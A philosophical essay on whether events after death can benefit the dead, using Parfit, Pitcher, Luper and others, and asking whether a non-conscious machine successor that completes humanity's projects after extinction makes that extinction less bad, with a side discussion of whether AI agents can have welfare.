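# Posthumous wishes and human extinction: whether a non-conscious successor that carries out humanity's projects adds value

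## The two futures and the theories of well-being behind the question

People want things to happen after they die. A parent wants the children to do well, and a mathematician wants somebody to settle the conjecture she worked on for thirty years. Some philosophers hold that the dead person's life went better if such a wish comes true (posthumous benefit) and worse if it fails (posthumous harm). Others think this idea is confused, because the dead can no longer be helped or harmed. The usual examples are wills and reputations, but the dispute also applies to an extreme case in which everybody is dead and only a civilization of machines that feel nothing remains to carry out humanity's wishes. Does their work make the end of humanity any less bad?

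### One extinction, two sequels

The question can be posed by comparing two futures in which the last people die on the same day from the same disease, which nobody made and no machine spread. In the first, called the plain ending here, the archives rot and no agent or civilization ever exists again. In the second, machines outlive humanity. They finish the proofs that mathematicians had left open, keep the archives readable and settle other planets, all because people had wanted these things. These machines, called a non-conscious successor here, plan and build with great skill but experience nothing.

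The term "human extinction" ordinarily covers both futures. An essay in Salon (2023) separates terminal extinction, in which the species dies out for good, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. The plain ending is both terminal and final, while the machines' future is only terminal. Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that different meanings of "human extinction" can lead to conflicting conclusions about which future would be best.

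Humanity dies of the same disease in both futures because the comparison is only about what Torres calls Being Extinct, the condition after extinction, and not Going Extinct, the process. If the machines had killed everyone, their future would contain a mass murder that the plain ending lacked, and it would be hard to judge the aftermath apart from the crime. The murder would also affect people's wishes, since few people want their killers to inherit their unfinished work. Everyone must also die with the same expectations in both futures, whether or not those expectations turn out to be right. If the last generation in one future took comfort from the thought that machines would carry on, its last years would be happier, and that is an ordinary benefit to living people.

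When all this is held fixed, neither future contains the later people who would have had good lives. Their loss is the best-known reason for thinking extinction worse than the deaths it involves, but it can't make one of these futures better than the other. If the machines' future is better, the candidate explanation is what it does for the people who did live.

The claim at issue is the weak one that the machines' future is *less bad* than the plain ending. It would be true if the plain ending scored minus 1,000 and the machines' future minus 999. Calling the machines' future good would require showing that its value is above zero. Someone can accept the weak claim and still think it would be mad to act on it, because whether the machines' future is worth bringing about also depends on considerations such as what the successor would cost, whether building it would make extinction more likely,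 and whether the same effort could have kept people alive or left the world to beings who can enjoy it.

"Conscious" here means phenomenally conscious. A creature is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, as there is for a person who is awake or dreaming but not for a person under general anaesthesia. Philosophers distinguish this from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action. The machines may have a great deal of access consciousness. *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* illustrates the difference by imagining that God offers to leave a person with only access consciousness. The person would keep only structural sophistication and would be an automaton, though quite a complicated one.

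### What makes a life go well

Well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from other kinds of goodness with the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good *for* the painting. It also describes a possible world that contains only a Vermeer. Perhaps that world has some value. If so, a planet of well-kept archives might too, even with nobody there to benefit. That would be a reason to prefer the machines' future, but one unrelated to the welfare of the dead.

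Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, sorted theories of well-being into three kinds, and philosophers still use the division.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. On this view the two futures are equally good for everyone who ever lived, whatever the machines go on to prove or build, because by stipulation both contain the same human experiences up to the last day and no experience after it. Parfit describes another version, preference-hedonism, on which one experience is better than another if the person prefers it. Near the end of his life Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric, and on preference-hedonism his life went better that way. But this theory too counts only what a person could notice by introspection, and Parfit concludes that, for a preference-hedonist,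 nothing bad can happen to me once I am dead. By the same reasoning, nothing good can happen to me then either. For a convinced hedonist, this settles the question as far as the welfare of the dead is concerned.

Many philosophers are not convinced by hedonism, often because of the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its users any experiences they wanted for the rest of their lives. Many people judge that a life inside the machine, even one that felt wonderful, would be worse than a life outside it. If they are right, how well a life goes depends on more than how it feels.

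Desire-fulfilment theorists hold that a person's life goes better when things are as they want, whether or not they ever find out. A man who wants his friends to be honest with him is worse off if they lie, even if he always believes them. People wanted the proofs finished, and that happens in only one of the two futures. Whether this makes their lives go better depends on which desires count. Parfit rejected the version that counts all desires and described a narrower one, the success theory, which counts only desires about one's own life.

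Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of goods include knowledge, the development of one's abilities, and being a good parent; his examples of bads include being deceived and being slandered. The machines cannot give a dead mathematician knowledge of a proof, but they could perhaps keep her reputation free of slander. Achievement, which often appears on such lists, looks like a more promising way for them to benefit the dead, if the success of a life's work depends partly on what others later make of it.

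The argument for the successor does not need the whole desire-fulfilment theory. Mogensen (2024) notes in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* that an objective list can include fulfilled desires as one good among others, and that some hybrid theories count the fulfilment of desires for things worth having. Under any of these theories, the two futures could differ in value. Of the three families, only hedonism rules this out from the start.

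### Whether anything is good for the machines

The comparison has so far treated the machines only as a means of carrying out humanity's wishes, and it assumes that nothing is good or bad for the machines themselves. If that assumption is false, a civilization spread over many planets might contain trillions of machines whose lives go well or badly, and their welfare would far outweigh anything the dead could gain or lose.

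Some philosophers reject this assumption. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that certain existing AI systems may have welfare, and that this does not depend on their being conscious. Their main example is the language agent, a program built around a large language model, with files that record the agent's observations, desires and plans in plain English. Researchers gave one such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and included their answers in its plan.

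On a popular theory, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This theory doesn't require experience, so it implies that the agent wanted the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find that several rival theories of desire give the same answer, though not all do. If wanting something requires a disposition to feel pleasure at it, an agent that cannot feel cannot want. But if the agent did want the party to succeed, and getting what one wants is good for one, then the party's success was good for the agent.

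Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue against the natural reply that fulfilled desires benefit only conscious beings. They propose a principle called Simple Connection, which holds that an individual has welfare if and only if it can possess at least one of the things that make lives go well. They support it with a thought experiment about a zombie, a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. Suppose the zombie gains one unchanging experience, such as a plain white visual field or a constant faint pleasure. If its fulfilled desires did not benefit it before, it is hard to believe that they start to benefit it now. So merely being conscious does not seem to be what makes a fulfilled desire beneficial. They argue that the possibility of AI systems having welfare deserves significant probability, but they do not claim to have proved that AI systems have it.

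Veit replies in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that the added experiences are the wrong kind. Seeing a white field is neither pleasant nor painful, and the faint pleasure is unrelated to anything the zombie wants. If the being felt satisfaction when it got what it wanted, the judgement would change. He also objects to Simple Connection itself. Health is plausibly good for those who have welfare, and a bacterium can be healthy, but nobody concludes from this that bacteria have welfare.

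The argument for the successor requires that fulfilled desires benefit dead people who will never feel the fulfilment, but do nothing for machines that never feel anything. Veit holds that these claims are consistent. On his view, a being must be capable of good or bad experiences to have welfare at all, but once it has welfare, a desire fulfilled in its sleep, or even after its death, can count towards that welfare. He adds that the person must have consciously experienced the desire at least once, since otherwise it is alien to him or her. The position is consistent, but someone who agrees that feeling is irrelevant to whether a particular fulfilment counts may fairly ask why it should determine who can benefit.

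Mogensen takes a middle course. He distinguishes a broad sense of desire, which covers whatever people are motivated to bring about, from a narrower one, which covers only what attracts them. Someone who leaves the last slice of pizza out of politeness does what he is most motivated to do, but still gives up something he wanted. Mogensen thinks that only the narrower kind of desire is a plausible source of welfare, and that it involves positive emotion or a disposition to it. Machines that pursue goals without any emotion would then have no welfare. But he also argues that emotions can occur without consciousness, so on his view we can safely assume that nothing is good or bad for the successor only if it lacks unconscious emotions as well as experiences. That assumption concerns only welfare, and Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that autonomy can give a being moral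 standing even if it has no welfare.

Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, reports that few people think consciousness is unnecessary for moral significance, although *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several recent works that allow AI systems welfare, rights or moral standing without it. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI researchers, forecasters and philosophers. They asked how likely it is that a machine with "no capacity for subjective experience" could still have "the capacity for welfare", defined as the capacity to be benefited or harmed in a way that matters morally in itself. The question covered only systems with roughly human capacity or more. Among the 50 people who answered, the median estimate was 10% and the mean was 19.7%, which implies that a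 minority gave much higher estimates.

I would not rely heavily on the 10% figure. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously, and respondents answered this item poorly by their own account. Some could not make sense of the question, others said they had never thought about it, and those who tied welfare to experience hardly engaged with the published arguments against doing so. Even a 10% chance that such systems can have welfare could also outweigh everything else in the comparison if there were a whole civilization of them. I make the assumption in order to test the wishes of the dead on their own.

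### What the argument has to establish

With the machines' own welfare set aside, the case rests on people who are gone. Arguments from sacrifice, unfinished projects and duties to the dead do not require the dead to benefit. The argument from their welfare does, and it needs five claims, in this order:

1. Events after a person's death can make that person's life better or worse. If they cannot, the two futures are equal for the dead.
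2. The wishes that the successor carries out are among those that bear on well-being. A wish that people's descendants reach other planets is a long way from a wish about one's own life.
3. Machines without experience can fulfil those wishes. Someone who hoped for the exploration of space may have been hoping for explorers who would marvel at it.
4. Fulfilling a wish that nobody holds any longer makes the outcome as a whole better.
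5. The improvement is big enough to matter beside the loss of humanity. If it is tiny, the successor's future is still less bad than the plain ending, but hardly anyone would have reason to care.

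## Whether anything after death can be good or bad for the person who died

Epicurus thought that death is nothing to us. While we exist, death has not come, and once it comes, we no longer exist to be harmed by it. He was writing about death itself, but the argument applies at least as well to everything that happens afterwards. If the machines settle the mathematician's conjecture three hundred years after the last human being has died, the argument implies that this is not good for the mathematician or any other human, because none of them still exists.

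People rarely behave as if they agreed with Epicurus. Luper (2018), in *The moral standing of the dead*, observes that some of us go to great lengths to carry out the final wishes of the dead, as though we could act in their interests and owed it to them to do so. Yet the dead do not exist, and it is hard to see how anything could be good or bad for someone who doesn't exist. (The puzzle arises only if there is no afterlife. If the mathematician could watch the machines from heaven, they could please her in the ordinary way.)

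Luper sets out the Epicurean argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Death* (2002). An event can affect people only by causing something in them. Nothing can cause anything in people who do not exist, so an event after their deaths cannot affect them while they are dead. It cannot affect them while they are alive either, because causes do not work backwards in time. If an event has to affect people at some time in order to harm or benefit them, then nothing that happens after they die can do either.

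The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks the machines could benefit the dead has to reject a premise. Hardly anyone defends backward causation. Most defenders of posthumous benefit hold that events can affect people without causing anything in them, and a few hold that people can be benefited or harmed at times when they don't exist.

### Harms that nobody feels

Aristotle reported a common belief that things can be good or bad for a dead person, just as they can be for a living person who is unaware of them. In *Posthumous Harm*, Heathwood (2025) considers this comparison the most important argument that events after death can harm us.

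Thomas Nagel gave the best-known version of the case in 1970. A man's friends betray and ridicule him behind his back, and people who despise him are polite to his face. Nagel thought this was plainly a misfortune for the man even if he never suffered from it, contrary to the view that what you don't know can't hurt you. Joel Feinberg (1984) imagined someone libeling him among people whose good opinion he cherished, without his ever finding out. Feinberg held that he had an interest in a good reputation for its own sake, in addition to his interest in avoiding hurt feelings and loss of income, and that the libel damaged that interest whether or not he heard of it.

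Both cases are about living people, and Kultgen (2022), in *Posthumous Repugnancy*, points out a gap in Feinberg's. A man can be unaware of a libel and still feel its effects. He might stop receiving invitations, for example, and spend his evenings wondering why. The harm may then lie entirely in that experience, which a dead person can't have. The argument therefore needs a victim who is not only unaware of the event but unaffected by it for the rest of his life. Nagel closes the gap by stipulating that the man does not suffer as a result. The right test case is one in which the victim's experience, up to the day he dies, is exactly what it would have been if his friends had been loyal.

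Many people still think that this man's life went worse than he believed. If they are right, an event can be good or bad for people without affecting their experience, and what Heathwood calls the Experience Requirement is false.

This only partly supports the claim that the dead can be harmed. Feinberg suggested that legal doubts about a dead man's interest in his reputation come from the maxim that what he doesn't know can't hurt him. Someone whose only objection to posthumous harm was that maxim should now accept that such harm is possible. But the betrayed man exists while his friends are laughing at him, whereas the mathematician will not exist when the machines finish her proof. Someone who thinks this difference matters can accept Nagel's case and still agree with Epicurus. Others reverse the argument, such as the philosopher Ernest Partridge, who was so sure that nothing can harm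 the dead that he treated this as evidence that harm must be felt.

### Who is left to benefit

In the 1970s, Feinberg wrote what Heathwood thinks may be the first extended discussion of posthumous harm in Western philosophy. In his first attempt to find a subject for the harm, in 1977, he proposed that the true subjects of harm are interests. On this view, a person's interest in a good name can outlast her, much as the debts of her estate do, and a slander after her funeral harms that surviving interest.

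Partridge objected in 1981 that an interest must belong to somebody, and that after death there is nobody for it to belong to. *The interests of the dead*, a book chapter by the philosopher Geoffrey Scarre, quotes Partridge as saying, "Nothing happens to the dead." Partridge thought that talk of harm *to* the dead was literally senseless, because the preposition had no object. It is also unclear why anyone should mind if the thing harmed is an interest and not a person. By 1984 Feinberg had given up the idea that the interest itself is harmed, writing that it treated the matter "as if each interest were a little person in its own right".

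*Feinberg's Theory of “Preposthumous” Harm* (Waluchow, 1986) notes that Feinberg had found a better answer in George Pitcher's *The Misfortunes of the Dead*, which was then unpublished and appeared later in 1984. Pitcher observed that we can describe a dead person either as she is now or as she was when she was alive. He called these the post-mortem and the ante-mortem person. The post-mortem person is "so much dust", in a phrase of Pitcher's quoted in *I Owe It to Her* (Franchitti), and nothing can benefit dust. Pitcher held that later events harm or benefit only the ante-mortem person. So the finished proof benefits the mathematician as she was when she was alive and wanted it, and she certainly existed then, though she doesn't now.

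Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, discusses the example Pitcher used to argue that an event after someone's death can be a misfortune for them while they were alive. The philosopher George Berkeley had a son, William, who died at fourteen. In the example, a genetic condition had made the early death inevitable. Berkeley would have been miserable had he known, but Pitcher thinks William's fate was a misfortune for his father even if he did not know, because the bad thing was that William was going to die young, not that Berkeley knew it. If Berkeley had died first, it would still have been true during his life that William was going to die young. On this view, Berkeley would have suffered the same misfortune while he was alive, although the death came later.

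This example is easier than most because the defect that caused the boy's genetic condition was already present in his cells during Berkeley's lifetime. In the mathematician's case, it may still be wholly undecided when she dies whether machines will ever take up her conjecture. To cover her case, Pitcher needs the stronger claim that an event can bear on an earlier life even if nothing during that life made the event inevitable.

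### How a later event can make something true earlier

He supported the stronger claim with an example. If somebody blows up the world during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, then Reagan was already the second-to-last president while he was in office. The explosion makes that description true of him without changing him or causing anything during his term, though nobody could have known at the time that it was true.

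The same holds for wishes about the future. The mathematician wants somebody to settle her conjecture, and whether that wish will come true depends on later events. If the machines settle the conjecture in three hundred years, then her wish was going to come true when she had it. On Pitcher's view, that is how the proof benefits her. Our two futures differ in whether the hopes many people had lived with were going to be fulfilled.

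James Stacey Taylor, who defends what he calls "full-blooded epicureanism" in *Death, posthumous harm, and bioethics* (2012), accepts that later events can make earlier descriptions true, but asks why this should ever be a harm. The question is a good one because most descriptions that become true of the dead don't matter to them. If Reagan had turned out to be the second-to-last president, that would have been neither good nor bad for him. What makes the mathematician's case different?

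Heathwood answers on behalf of Pitcher's side in two steps. The first is that finishing the proof makes it true that she had a wish that was fulfilled, and Taylor can agree with that. The second is the general principle that having a fulfilled wish is good for the person who has it. Neither step involves backward causation, so that objection fails. Taylor rejects the principle, since he defends hedonism in the same book. The dispute is therefore the familiar one about what makes a life go well, rather than one about time. Those who accept the principle can say who is benefited or harmed. *Privacy law and the dead a reappraisal part II* bases a right to privacy after death on David Boonin's book *Dead Wrong* (2019), in which the victim is the person as they were when alive, who is harmed by the frustration of a desire.

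Hauskeller objects for a different reason. He argues that the future is open, so the destruction of his book after his death can't already be settled while he is alive. If it was already true during Barack Obama's presidency that Obama was the second-to-last president, then nobody could follow Donald Trump, and the whole future must be fixed.

This argument infers that an event must happen from the fact that it will, which doesn't follow. If a coin tossed tomorrow lands heads, a guess of heads today was right, even though the coin could have landed tails. Even philosophers who think there are no truths yet about undecided matters can keep most of Pitcher's account. As Heathwood says, they can hold that a wish becomes fulfilled only once the wished-for event happens. That may be awkward to believe, but it doesn't require anything to cause something in the past.

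Hauskeller also worries that on Pitcher's view no life is ever finished. He imagines writing a masterpiece that is lost after his death, rediscovered two centuries later in a secret copy, and forgotten again after a thousand years, so that his life goes from good to bad to good to bad. Pitcher can deny that the life changes in this way, because if the outcome was true all along, only other people's knowledge of it changes. But he has to accept that events a million years from now could bear on how well Hauskeller's life is going today, which Hauskeller finds very hard to believe.

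This implication matters for the machines' future, because settling other planets might take thousands of years. Scarre (2013), in *The vulnerability of the dead*, suggests that an event's distance in time matters only insofar as it affects how much the person cared about the event. King Priam of Troy probably cared more about the city's next decade than about its next century, so its fall would have been less bad for him if it had come a hundred years after his death. A poet who longs for immortal fame might care more about being remembered in two thousand years than in two hundred. By that standard, the delay need not make the machines' achievements any less good for people who have died, provided that those people's wishes extended that far ahead.

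### When the benefit occurs

If the finished proof is good for the mathematician, it seems fair to ask when she benefits. Followers of Pitcher usually answer that she benefits at the times when she held the wish. Since she existed then, this answer avoids the problem of a benefit with no one to receive it.

On Feinberg's account, a person harmed by an event after their death is harmed while still alive. Waluchow calls such harms "preposthumous" and objects that Feinberg should then date ordinary harms the same way. Suppose it is October and a man's best friend is going to betray him next March. He already wants loyal friends, so on this view he is already suffering the harm, though most people would say that it begins in March. Feinberg could limit his account to the dead, but Waluchow doubts that anyone could explain why harms to the dead should come before their causes when harms to the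 living do not. Even Luper, who defends posthumous harm, concedes that people don't usually think they have got what they want until it has happened.

Joan Callahan's 1987 objection is weaker. If a negligent undertaker buries a man who had asked for cremation, and this harms the man during his life, the undertaker seems to be to blame before he has done anything wrong. Raymond Belliotti replied that blame can begin with the act, whenever the harm occurs. We already separate the two when the harm comes after the act. If a company dumps toxic waste that will poison a child born years later, we blame the company as soon as it dumps the waste.

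Others date the benefit to the moment when the machines finish the proof. This fits how people ordinarily talk, but it places the benefit at a time when the mathematician no longer exists. It also fails when someone forms a wish after the event. Heathwood imagines a new baseball fan, Fabienne, who learns that the Los Angeles Dodgers played in the 2018 World Series and wants them to have won it. They lost, so on this view their defeat was bad for Fabienne in 2018, before she had any interest in baseball.

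Some philosophers argue that a person still exists in some form after death. Frugé (2022), in *Value After Death*, argues that we can make sense of some of our most central practices only if people can have well-being after they die. In another paper, he suggested that the dead continue as abstract objects. Daniel Sperling proposed a non-material "Human Subject" that always exists. Heathwood asks whether such an object would really be the person who died, and how something without consciousness could have well-being.

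A more modest proposal, that Socrates still exists in the past as distant places exist elsewhere, may be true but doesn't help much. Luper points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a shoe lacks many good things without being harmed, and that Socrates now seems no more able to receive good or evil than the shoe. Scarre makes a similar point about the dodo. Unlike unicorns, dodos once existed, but nobody thinks any dodos are suffering a misfortune today. If their extinction was bad for any dodos, it was bad for the ones that lived.

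### Whether a wish must last until it is fulfilled

The most serious objection to the argument for the successor is concurrentism, the view that fulfilling a wish benefits a person only if the person still has the wish when it is fulfilled. No wish about what happens after one's death can meet this condition, and everyone who wanted the machines to act will be dead by the time they do. If concurrentism is true, the machines cannot benefit any human, even if desires are otherwise what matters in a life.

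Its appeal comes from cases like one of Richard Brandt's, in which his six-year-old son wants to celebrate his own fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. Suppose that by fifty he has lost interest. Nobody would tell him he ought to ride anyway for the sake of the boy he was. An obvious explanation is that desires count only while we have them.

Defenders of posthumous benefit have another explanation, which is that many desires come with an unspoken condition. Someone who wants to go for a walk this evening usually wants to go only if she still feels like it then. The boy's wish was presumably of this kind, so nothing is lost if he stays at home. But nobody wants to be cremated only if they still want it when the day comes.

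Heathwood doubts that this is enough. Even if the boy had insisted at six that he wanted to ride a roller coaster at fifty whether or not he still cared to, it seems no misfortune for the grown man to skip it. Luper explains that we cancel a desire when we abandon it voluntarily, and that death is not a change of mind. Heathwood replies that the boy might have lost the desire through a blow to the head, and we would still ignore it. But Luper counts a change in our desires as voluntary unless we oppose it or would oppose it, and a man of fifty is unlikely to oppose losing his enthusiasm for roller coasters.

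The two cases also differ in whether a later self has rejected the wish. The man of fifty has his own view of how to spend the day, and it seems right that this view should prevail over a wish he made at six. On the last day of her life, the mathematician still wanted somebody to settle the conjecture, and she never reconsidered. Brandt's roller coaster case shows that people have authority over their own earlier wishes. It is much weaker evidence that a wish stops counting when its holder dies without having given it up. A concurrentist can still insist on the stricter rule, but one can accept Brandt's verdict about the roller coaster without accepting that rule.

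### Whether the benefit needs a date at all

Perhaps the request for a date is a mistake. Luper favours comparativism, on which we find out what an event is worth to a person by comparing whole lives. Take how good the person's life is, added up over all of it, in the world where the event happens. Then subtract how good it would have been in the most similar world where the event does not happen. With S for the person and E for the event, the formula is

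V(S, E) = IV(S, world with E) − IV(S, world without E),

where IV is how good the whole life is for S. If the mathematician's life is worth 103 with the finished proof and 100 without it (the numbers are invented), then the proof is worth 3 to her.

Luper illustrates the formula with a woman called Hilda, who dies at 25. Her life up to then is worth 250, and it would have been worth 450 if she had lived on, so her death makes her life worth 200 less. This loss doesn't have to occur at a particular time. Hilda wasn't worse off while she was alive, and she did not exist afterwards. If an early death can be bad for her without being bad for her at any moment, the proof can be good for the mathematician in the same way.

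Heathwood objects to some versions of the idea that benefits and harms need not have dates. A headache is bad for us while it lasts, so some harms do have dates, and a theory on which only posthumous benefits and harms lack them looks ad hoc. Luper's version avoids this charge fairly well because he assesses every event by its effect on the whole life, whether or not it also makes us better or worse off for a while. His approach removes the need to date a posthumous benefit or harm, but it leaves open whether a wish fulfilled after death counts toward the value of the life.

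Levenbook (2013), in *Welfare and Harm After Death*, also tries to avoid taking sides about timing. She attacks the assumption that nothing that happens after a person's death can lower that person's welfare. She argues that some facts about people can depend on what happens after they die, including whether others respect or violate their rights. If a woman has a right that her publisher print her book unaltered, the publisher can violate that right after her funeral. In a shorter summary of the work, Levenbook concedes that she has established only what many regard as a necessary condition for posthumous harm, since someone can agree that the publisher violates the woman's right and still deny that her life went any worse.

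Levenbook thinks that some treatment is bad for people whether or not they have wishes about it. She argues that sexual abuse degrades a woman in a coma who will never learn of it, and that abuse of a corpse degrades the person whose corpse it is. Even if she is right, the absence of such treatment doesn't make the machines' future better for the dead than the plain ending, because after the plain ending nobody is left to degrade or slander them. For the machines' future to be better for the dead, the machines must add something good, such as the success of a life's work, or prevent something else bad, such as the failure of a wish.

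### What people think about finished lives

Christopher Belshaw thinks that arguments that the dead can be harmed misuse the word "harm". He argues that something harms you only if it makes your internal condition worse than it was or would otherwise have been, and the dead have no internal condition. An author's book might fail or triumph after her death, but "either way," he writes, "your experience is the same." Walter Glannon similarly holds that harm requires a real change in a person's body or mind.

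Scarre grants that the dead undergo no such change. Only their relations to other things change, as when a woman becomes a widow because her husband has died far away, although nothing has yet happened in her. But such relations can matter to people. We want others to love and respect us, and it would be odd to want this only until we die. Fred Feldman offers another reply to Belshaw's objection. Even if the word "harm" implies that somebody is there to suffer it, an event can be *bad for* a person who no longer exists, if her life as a whole would have been better without it. The argument for the successor can be made in these terms, without using the word "harm".

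Belshaw also disagrees with Luper about a researcher who devotes years to finding a cure for lung cancer within a decade, but dies before it is found. Luper thinks it is good for the researcher if someone else finds the cure in time. Belshaw agrees that the researcher took an interest in the cure, but denies that its discovery after his death could be in his interests. Scarre replies that this assumes what Belshaw needs to prove, since a cure that makes no difference to the researcher's experience is irrelevant only if experience is all that counts.

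Scarre begins with Priam, who in the legend lives to see the Greeks destroy Troy and kill his children. If he had died while their fleet was still at sea and nobody in the city suspected anything, he would have died content. Yet it is hard to believe that this would have made everything all right for him, since all he had built was about to collapse. Scarre then invents a painter, Vin Gough, who craves the approval of critics, never gets it, and dies poor and miserable. After his death everyone recognises him as a genius. His ambition has been fulfilled, but few of us would conclude that his life went well after all. Scarre thinks we judge the two cases differently because we focus on the ruin of Priam's achievements in one and on the painter's unhappiness in the other. If Vin Gough had painted confidently for posterity, caring little about the critics of his own day, the later fame would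 look much more like a success for him.

Psychologists have tested judgements like these. *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* (2009) reports an experiment in which 68 students at the University of Pennsylvania read eighteen short life stories and rated each life from 0 to 100. Two of the lives appeared in both a short and a longer version. In the short version of one, Alex discovers a drug that cures a painful disease and dies a celebrated man. The longer version adds that after his death people find out that the drug causes birth defects and has done more harm than good. In the short version of the other, José is imprisoned as a traitor at 35 and dies in prison at 75. The longer version adds that his country later honours him as a hero and one of its most forward-looking political thinkers.

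As expected, the endings lowered the ratings for Alex and raised them for José. The students still considered José's life a bad one. Even with the posthumous honours, its average score was 41.1, the second lowest of all the stories, while an uneventful life with a family and a fly-fishing hobby scored 68.1. This is roughly what Scarre would predict from the case of Vin Gough. Religious students did not respond noticeably more strongly than others. The students were also not simply favouring gripping stories, since 38 other undergraduates rated how engaging the stories were, and their ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with how good the lives seemed.

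The experiment shows that events after death influence how people judge a life, but it gives only weak support to Pitcher's view. The posthumous endings also changed the students' estimates of how happy the lives were, by about half as much as they changed the ratings of goodness. A discovery made after Alex died cannot have made him less happy, so the students probably let their knowledge of it affect all their judgements of him. This may explain some of the effect on goodness. The endings also gave the students new information about the lives themselves. Alex's drug may have been injuring babies while he was receiving his honours, and José had been a far-sighted thinker all along. A better test would keep the life the same and vary only what other people did afterwards.

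Vin Gough's case is a bigger problem than Priam's for the claim that the machines benefit the dead, because what they offer looks like his kind of success. But suppose the sceptics are only half right, and fulfilling a wish after death does its holder no good while frustrating it is still bad for her. That would be enough for the weak claim. The mathematician's wish fails in the plain ending, as do countless others, but not in the machines' future. The machines would have prevented a failure that was bad for her, even though they added nothing good to her life. Anyone who denies even this has to hold that Priam lost nothing if he died before the ships arrived.

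## Which wishes bear on how well a life went

Suppose that the machines can benefit the mathematician after her death by bringing about something she wanted. It doesn't follow that they benefit her by bringing about *anything* she wanted. Like most people, she wanted a great many things, and some of them had very little to do with her. Here are five wishes that she still had on the day she died:

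- that somebody prove her conjecture, by whatever method
- that somebody complete her own half-finished proof
- that her children flourish
- that the library in her town survive
- that intelligence spread to other stars

All five wishes are sensible, so we can ignore the philosophers' puzzle cases about people who want to spend their lives counting blades of grass. But even a sensible wish can come true without benefiting the person who had it.

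### The stranger who recovers

The simplest view, which Parfit calls the unrestricted theory, is that what is best for people is whatever would best fulfil all of their desires, throughout their lives. On this theory, fulfilling any of the five wishes would be good for the mathematician.

Parfit thinks one example is enough to refute the unrestricted theory. He imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels sorry for the stranger and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger later recovers. The theory implies that the recovery made Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible.

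Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, changes the example so that Parfit goes on wanting the stranger to recover for years, and somebody tells him on the day it happens. He would be pleased, and the pleasure would be good for him, but it is still hard to see how the recovery itself made him any better off. So the objection doesn't depend on Parfit's sympathy fading or on his never getting the news, and it isn't just a prejudice against benefits that nobody feels.

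Mark Overvold raised another problem for the unrestricted theory in 1980. If a woman wants, on balance, to give most of her money to charity, then she gets what she most wants by giving it away, so the theory seems to imply that she has sacrificed nothing. Heathwood argues in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* that even a completely unrestricted theory can allow for self-sacrifice if it takes the right form. That helps with the charity case, but it doesn't make it any more plausible that the stranger's recovery benefits Parfit. According to Barrett, most philosophers find such a benefit too implausible to accept.

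The unrestricted theory would support the argument for the successor. If machines reached other stars, this would benefit everyone who had ever sincerely hoped that intelligence would get there, including a boy who hoped for it one evening after watching a Moon landing on television. But the boy's hope is like Parfit's wish that the stranger recover. If the recovery doesn't benefit Parfit, it's hard to see why the settlement of a distant planet would benefit the boy.

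The case of the man whose friends secretly betray him also gives us no reason to count a wish about the stars. The review *David Boonin, Dead Wrong* describes how Boonin argues from harms that nobody feels to a principle about the satisfaction of desires. But the betrayed man wanted his own friends to be loyal to him, and we can explain his misfortune by counting only wishes that involve the person who has them.

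### The exile and his children

Parfit's alternative, the success theory, counts only preferences about one's own life. On this theory, the stranger's recovery doesn't make Parfit's life go better, because his wish was about the stranger's life.

It isn't always obvious which wishes are about one's own life. Parfit imagines that he is an exile who can't communicate with his children and wants their lives to go well. An avalanche kills one of them, and he never learns of it. According to the success theory, the child's death is not bad for Parfit.

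Parfit then changes the story so that, before his exile, he tried hard to give his children the right education, good habits and psychological strength. Their lives still go badly. One can't find work because of the education Parfit gave him, another has a mental breakdown, and another becomes a petty thief. These failures are partly the result of mistakes Parfit made as a parent. One of his strongest desires was to be a successful parent, so on the success theory, his own life went worse because he failed at this, even though he will never know.

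Suppose that the children's lives go wrong only after the exile has died. Some success theorists would say that this doesn't affect how well his life went, because we should ignore the desires of the dead. Parfit replies that they have already agreed that the exile's failure is bad for him although he never learns of it. "All that my death does," he writes, "is to ensure that I will never know this." If not knowing makes no difference while the exile is alive, it can't make a difference once he is dead. And if asked, he would have said that he wanted it to be true, even after his death, that he had been a successful parent.

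This is a good argument against success theorists who had no other reason for ignoring the dead. It is weaker against a determined Epicurean, because death not only keeps the father ignorant but also ends his existence and his desire. To meet those objections, Parfit needs something like the view that later events harm the person as he was while alive, and the point that a man who dies still wanting something has not changed his mind. If Parfit has both, I see no remaining reason to treat the dead father differently from the exile.

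### The trouble with rewording a wish

The success theory seems easy to get around by rewording a wish. The exile could say that he wants to live the life of someone whose children's lives go well, which sounds like a wish about his own life. The mathematician could likewise want to live the life of someone whose species builds machines that reach the stars. If this worked, every wish would count, and the success theory would be the same as the unrestricted theory.

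Parfit rejects this rewording by comparing it to a Cambridge change, which a thing undergoes whenever what we can truly say about it changes. When Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, something really happens to him. The cut also makes it true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where Parfit would later cut himself shaving, but nothing has happened to Confucius. In the same way, the exile's reworded wish mentions his life but isn't really about it.

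This is a very good illustration, but it would exclude too much as a test of which wishes count. The son's stealing changes nothing in the dead father, just as the cut cheek changes nothing in Confucius. It changes nothing in the father who is alive in exile either. Yet Parfit counts the son's failure against the father's life in both versions of the story, so something else must distinguish the thief from the child in the avalanche.

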